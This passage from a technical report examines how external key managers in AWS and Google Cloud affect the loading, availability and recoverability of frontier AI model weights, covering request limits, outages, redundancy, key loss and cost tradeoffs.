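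Google's default is much lower. According to Google Cloud's *Quotas*, since 16 February 2026 a project has had 10,000 tokens per second in each region for external keys, and each encryption or decryption uses 100 tokens, so the limit is 100 operations per second, the same as before. Google now lets customers exceed their limits for most other keys if it has spare capacity, but it still rejects every external-key request over the limit.

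In the example of 200 servers and 500 files, loading the model takes 100,000 key releases with a data key for each file, or 200 with one data key for the whole model. A developer could also encrypt the files in groups of 25 before uploading them, which would need 20 data keys and 4,000 releases. The limits alone would make these loads take at least:

| Key releases | AWS external key, 1,800 per second | Google external key, 100 per second | AWS standard key, 100,000 per second |
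|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 56 seconds | 16 minutes 40 seconds | 1 second |
| 4,000 | 2.2 seconds | 40 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| 200 | 0.1 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.002 seconds |

Whether this matters depends on how long the load would otherwise take. If each server had a 100-gigabit-per-second connection and the storage service could keep up, copying two terabytes would take 160 seconds. Together, the servers would open about 625 files per second. That rate is well under AWS's limit, so the most detailed key-release record would add little or no time. It is more than six times Google's limit, so the load there would take almost 17 minutes instead of under three.

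If the download software fetches each file in eight pieces, the load could need 800,000 releases, which would take at least 7 minutes 24 seconds at AWS. A developer should therefore count the releases in a trial load instead of estimating them from the number of files.

Google recommends a service that automatically adjusts a project's limits to its typical use. For a new project with heavy use, it also advises customers to increase traffic gradually over one or two weeks or to ask for a higher limit in advance. Asking in advance suits model weights better, because a project that loads a model twice a month has almost no typical use and then needs hundreds of releases per second within moments.

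The key manager also has to handle requests as fast as the provider sends them. AWS recommends one that can handle 1,800 requests per second. A developer whose equipment can handle only 1,000 can ask AWS to lower the request limit, so that AWS KMS rejects the excess immediately instead of sending requests that will time out.

These limits don't protect against theft, because a thief needs only 500 releases for one complete copy, which would take 0.3 seconds at AWS's limit and 5 seconds at Google's. But an intruder could use the limits to cause an outage, by sending so many requests that the developer's own servers cannot get an answer. AWS's limit can include requests from several accounts that share a key store, so a developer should use a dedicated key store for its weights.

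### What an outage stops

When the key manager is unreachable, the developer's servers cannot open any file that needs a new key release. When AWS launched its external key product, it said that customers in this situation would be unable to start virtual machines, store or retrieve files in S3, or connect to their databases. It quoted one of the product's managers, who called the connection to the external keys "a very fragile path."

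While the external key manager is unavailable, a developer cannot load model weights, restart servers that need them, or add servers when demand rises. Uploads also need the wrapping key, so a training run cannot save checkpoints to storage that the external key protects. The run can continue, but if a machine fails before the key manager is back, the developer loses all the work since the last saved checkpoint. Training software should be able to hold a checkpoint in memory and retry the upload later.

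Servers that already have the model in memory can keep answering users, and an attached disk keeps working because its data key is in AWS's hardware. If S3 Bucket Keys are on, S3 can also keep decrypting files for a few minutes.

How much a short outage hurts depends on how often servers restart. Suppose each of the 200 servers restarts once every 30 days, at random. In an outage of one hour, the developer can expect to lose

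200 ÷ (30 × 24) ≈ 0.3 servers

Most users would notice nothing, but the effect would be much greater if the developer added servers every morning as demand grew, or if a power cut restarted all 200 servers at once. The worst case is an event that takes down both the servers and the key manager, which is a reason to keep the key manager at a separate site even if one next door would be faster.

Dependencies can also form a loop. If the proxy runs on a virtual machine whose disk is encrypted with the external key, the machine cannot start unless the proxy is already running. The same can happen with the system that logs administrators in to the key manager. These loops do no harm until everything has to restart, so the developer should test restarting from a complete shutdown.

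Recovery takes time even after the fault is gone. If a developer has disconnected its external key store in AWS KMS, reconnecting takes about five minutes. If the attempt fails, the developer has to disconnect the store again before retrying. Refusing requests at the proxy is easier to reverse than disconnecting the store, so it is better suited to a drill or a brief block during an investigation.

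### Why two key managers are not enough

A key manager that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year. Two of them, with failures that have nothing to do with each other, would both be down for a fraction of the time equal to

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

That is about 32 seconds a year. In practice, the two are likely to run the same software and receive the same configuration changes. If a tenth of each one's downtime comes from causes that affect both, they would be down together for at least 53 minutes a year, about a hundred times longer than calculated.

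AWS KMS stops communicating with a proxy when the proxy's TLS certificate expires, and everything the external key store protects becomes inaccessible until the customer renews the certificate. A second key manager behind the same proxy address doesn't help. AWS suggests setting an alarm for when the certificate has fewer than ten days left.

The connection to the external key manager also limits availability. For a customer whose applications run in one Google Cloud region, Google Cloud recommends a direct line configured for 99.9 percent availability. That line alone could be down for 8.8 hours a year, no matter how many key managers it connects to. A 99.99 percent configuration reduces this to about 53 minutes but requires connections in more than one region.

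Google's recommendations are meant to keep one failure from disabling a customer's whole key service. Google advises running at least two replicas of the service, each with at least three machines, so that a replica can keep working if one machine fails while another is being updated. For keys that serve several regions, it recommends at least two sites with two replicas each, or at least twelve machines in all. It also advises customers to change the software or settings of only one replica at a time, give the replicas independent power, and test whether each replica can decrypt data, not just whether it is reachable.

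Google also describes four ways to connect such a service:

| Architecture | Route | What happens when a site fails | Works with multi-region keys? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct line to one site | Private | Loads stop | No |
| Google load balancer with an internet address | Internet | Traffic goes to the nearest healthy region | Yes |
| Google load balancer on a private network, with two sites | Private | Traffic goes to the backup site | No |
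| Key manager run by a partner | Internet | The partner handles it | Yes |

A load balancer divides requests among several machines. Google recommends a private load balancer for most customers that run their own key manager, and it is probably the best choice for weights too. Unlike the internet version, it lets the developer name a backup site, but requests pass through extra virtual machines in Google Cloud, which add a little delay and can fail.

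A developer that moves its work to another region during an outage needs to prepare the keys beforehand. With a multi-region key at Google, requests come from whichever data centre takes over, which may be too far from the key manager to meet the 150-millisecond limit. At AWS, customers cannot move an external key store to another region. One KMS key cannot decrypt files encrypted under another, so the developer should keep a second copy of the weights in the backup region, encrypted under a KMS key there, with a key manager nearby.

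Many measures that make the key-release record trustworthy also make outages more likely. A proxy that writes each entry before it answers will stop when its disk is full. A rule that permits only planned loads will block an emergency restart if the deployment system has failed and cannot announce the restart. Developers should therefore have an emergency procedure, such as manual approval of a load by two people from different teams, and should test new rules against old requests. Google suggests that a key manager could show how many recent requests a new policy would have refused, and the key-release record contains the data for that check.

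Neither provider takes responsibility for the parts of the system that the developer runs. AWS makes the customer responsible for the availability, speed and durability of the external key. Google Cloud's service level agreement promises a certain level of availability for Cloud EKM, but Google notes that it has no control over the customer's key manager. Before relying on this agreement, a developer should check how it counts requests that fail because the key manager did not answer. The developer also needs a support contract with the key manager's vendor, since Google cannot repair systems outside its cloud.

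### Losing the key for good

Losing a key, unlike an outage, does permanent damage. The stored files are encrypted twice, so they become unreadable if either side's key is lost. Google and AWS both warn that they cannot recover data if the customer loses an external key. For a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, losing the weights this way could be worse than having them stolen, because the owner still has the weights after a theft.

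Most ways to lose a key are ordinary mistakes. An administrator may delete a wrapping key that appears unused because no server has loaded an archived model for a year. Someone may replace a key and delete the old version while old files still depend on it. The developer may restore its key manager from a backup made before the newest key was created. Fortanix describes restoring a full backup as a last resort because it returns the whole system to an earlier state and loses whatever the customer has created since. A developer should therefore back up a new wrapping key, and test the backup, before encrypting any weights with it.

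Data can appear lost even though the external key still exists. AWS KMS finds that key by an identifier that the customer cannot change later. If the identifier is an alias and somebody reassigns it to another key, decryption fails until the customer assigns it to the original key again.

Fortanix recommends requiring several administrators to approve a key's deletion, and offers a setting that keeps deletions reversible for a fixed period. Google advises customers to store copies of their keys in several places, keep offline backups of the most valuable keys, and leave time to undo a deletion.

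More backups make loss less likely but give a thief more places to look. A developer can reduce this conflict by keeping the backup in an offline HSM and dividing the secret that unlocks it into five shares, any three of which are enough. If each share has a 1 percent chance of being lost, and the losses are unrelated, the chance of losing at least three is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

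That is about one in 100,000, compared with one in 100 for a single secret. A thief would need the HSM and three shares, and would still have to get the provider to remove its own layer of encryption.

If someone destroys the provider's key, a backup of the developer's key will not recover the weights, so the developer also needs a copy of the weights that does not depend on the provider's KMS. The developer can encrypt this copy with its own software, under a different wrapping key, and store it offline outside the provider's cloud. It should not keep a fallback copy in the same cloud under a standard key, even for use during outages, because a thief could open that copy without sending a request to the developer.

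### Cheaper arrangements

AWS suggests a short-lived imported key as an alternative. The developer gives AWS KMS a copy of its wrapping key that expires after, say, an hour. During that hour, neither the 250-millisecond limit nor the 1,800-request limit applies. When the copy expires, AWS KMS deletes it, and the developer imports the key again before the next load.

If the developer loads its model once a day, the key is available to AWS for about 4 percent of the time. That helps against a thief who gets access for a few minutes at random, but does little against an intruder in AWS KMS who can wait for the next load and decrypt all 500 data keys in a fraction of a second. With an external key, that intruder would at least add 500 requests to the developer's record. The method also fails for a fleet that starts servers throughout the day, because the key would have to stay in AWS all the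 time. The developer would also need a wrapping key that can leave its HSM, at least in encrypted form.

For applications that cannot tolerate delays or outages, Google recommends keeping the key in its own KMS or Cloud HSM service. AWS similarly says that its standard keys offer the highest request rates and the lowest latency, and require the least work from the customer. These options are the right choice for a developer that trusts its provider.

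A third option is to bypass the provider's KMS. If the developer's loading software sends the wrapped data key to the developer's own key manager, the developer sets the time limit. A two-second request then causes a short delay instead of a failure, and the provider's KMS limits do not apply. The same is true when the key manager releases a data key directly to an attested machine. This approach takes more engineering work, and a key manager outage still stops every load, but it removes the strictest constraints without giving the provider the key.

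A developer can also keep the provider's KMS in the path and request fewer releases from it. AWS recommends that customers who exceed their request limits reuse data keys. Alternatively, ten servers can fetch the model from storage and pass it to the other 190 over the internal network, which reduces 100,000 releases to 5,000. Both methods make the record less informative, and with the second, 190 servers would get the weights without appearing in it. At AWS, the full record adds little or no time to a load, so neither method is worth the lost information. At Google's default limit, grouping the files under 20 data keys is a reasonable compromise until the developer gets a higher limit.

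### Whether the costs are worth it

AWS and Microsoft advise most customers against external keys, and AWS tells the rest to use them for as little data as possible. Google is more neutral, describing an "explicit risk tradeoff" between reliability and data protection.

AWS has some evidence for its view. Before the launch, some customers with no legal need for external keys had asked for them, and AWS says they all accepted one of its existing options once they understood the operational burden. AWS did not say how many there were or what they wanted to protect. It also has an interest in this conclusion, since customers who trust its own HSMs cause it fewer support problems. But the account is plausible, because a company that worries mainly about stolen passwords gains little from an external key and takes on a new way to lose its data.

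A frontier developer, by contrast, wants its own veto and audit path, which AWS KMS cannot provide however reliable it is. Even Fortanix, which sells external key management, tells customers to weigh data protection against availability.

The warnings also assume a workload that needs its keys constantly. A busy database may open thousands of small records per second for users who are waiting. An extra 35 milliseconds on each new key request can slow the whole application, and an outage can stop it within minutes. A model server needs its keys in one burst at the start. Even if it opened 500 files one after another, with a new connection for each, the network would add

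500 × 105 milliseconds = 52.5 seconds

Open connections reduce the wait to 17.5 seconds, and a server that opens many files at once would wait much less. Once the files are open, the server may run for weeks without another request. The developer also writes the loading software, so the software can retry a failed request without users noticing.

Some uses of a model need more capacity and a more reliable key service than a fleet that loads one model and keeps it. A company that runs thousands of customised models and swaps them in and out of memory as customers ask for them has a workload more like a database's. So does a training run that saves a checkpoint every few minutes.

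Money is unlikely to determine whether a frontier developer holds its keys externally. AWS charges $1 per key per month wherever the key is, so the extra cost is for HSMs, network lines, and staff who can respond at any hour. That cost is substantial for an ordinary company but small compared with the cost of training a leading model. The developer will probably find it harder to spare engineers who can run a key service at least as reliably as the cloud provider does.

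External keys cause the least disruption where they protect weights best. The developer of an archived checkpoint can wait a day for a key manager to recover, and needs to worry only about losing the key. A fleet that loads weights on a schedule can survive a short outage, but needs a nearby key service with tested backups. The disruption is greatest for a fleet that adds and removes ordinary servers all day, because it can't add servers during an outage. External keys also protect this fleet least, because its weights are always in memory on some server. A developer running such a fleet on a limited security budget should probably protect the servers' memory first.
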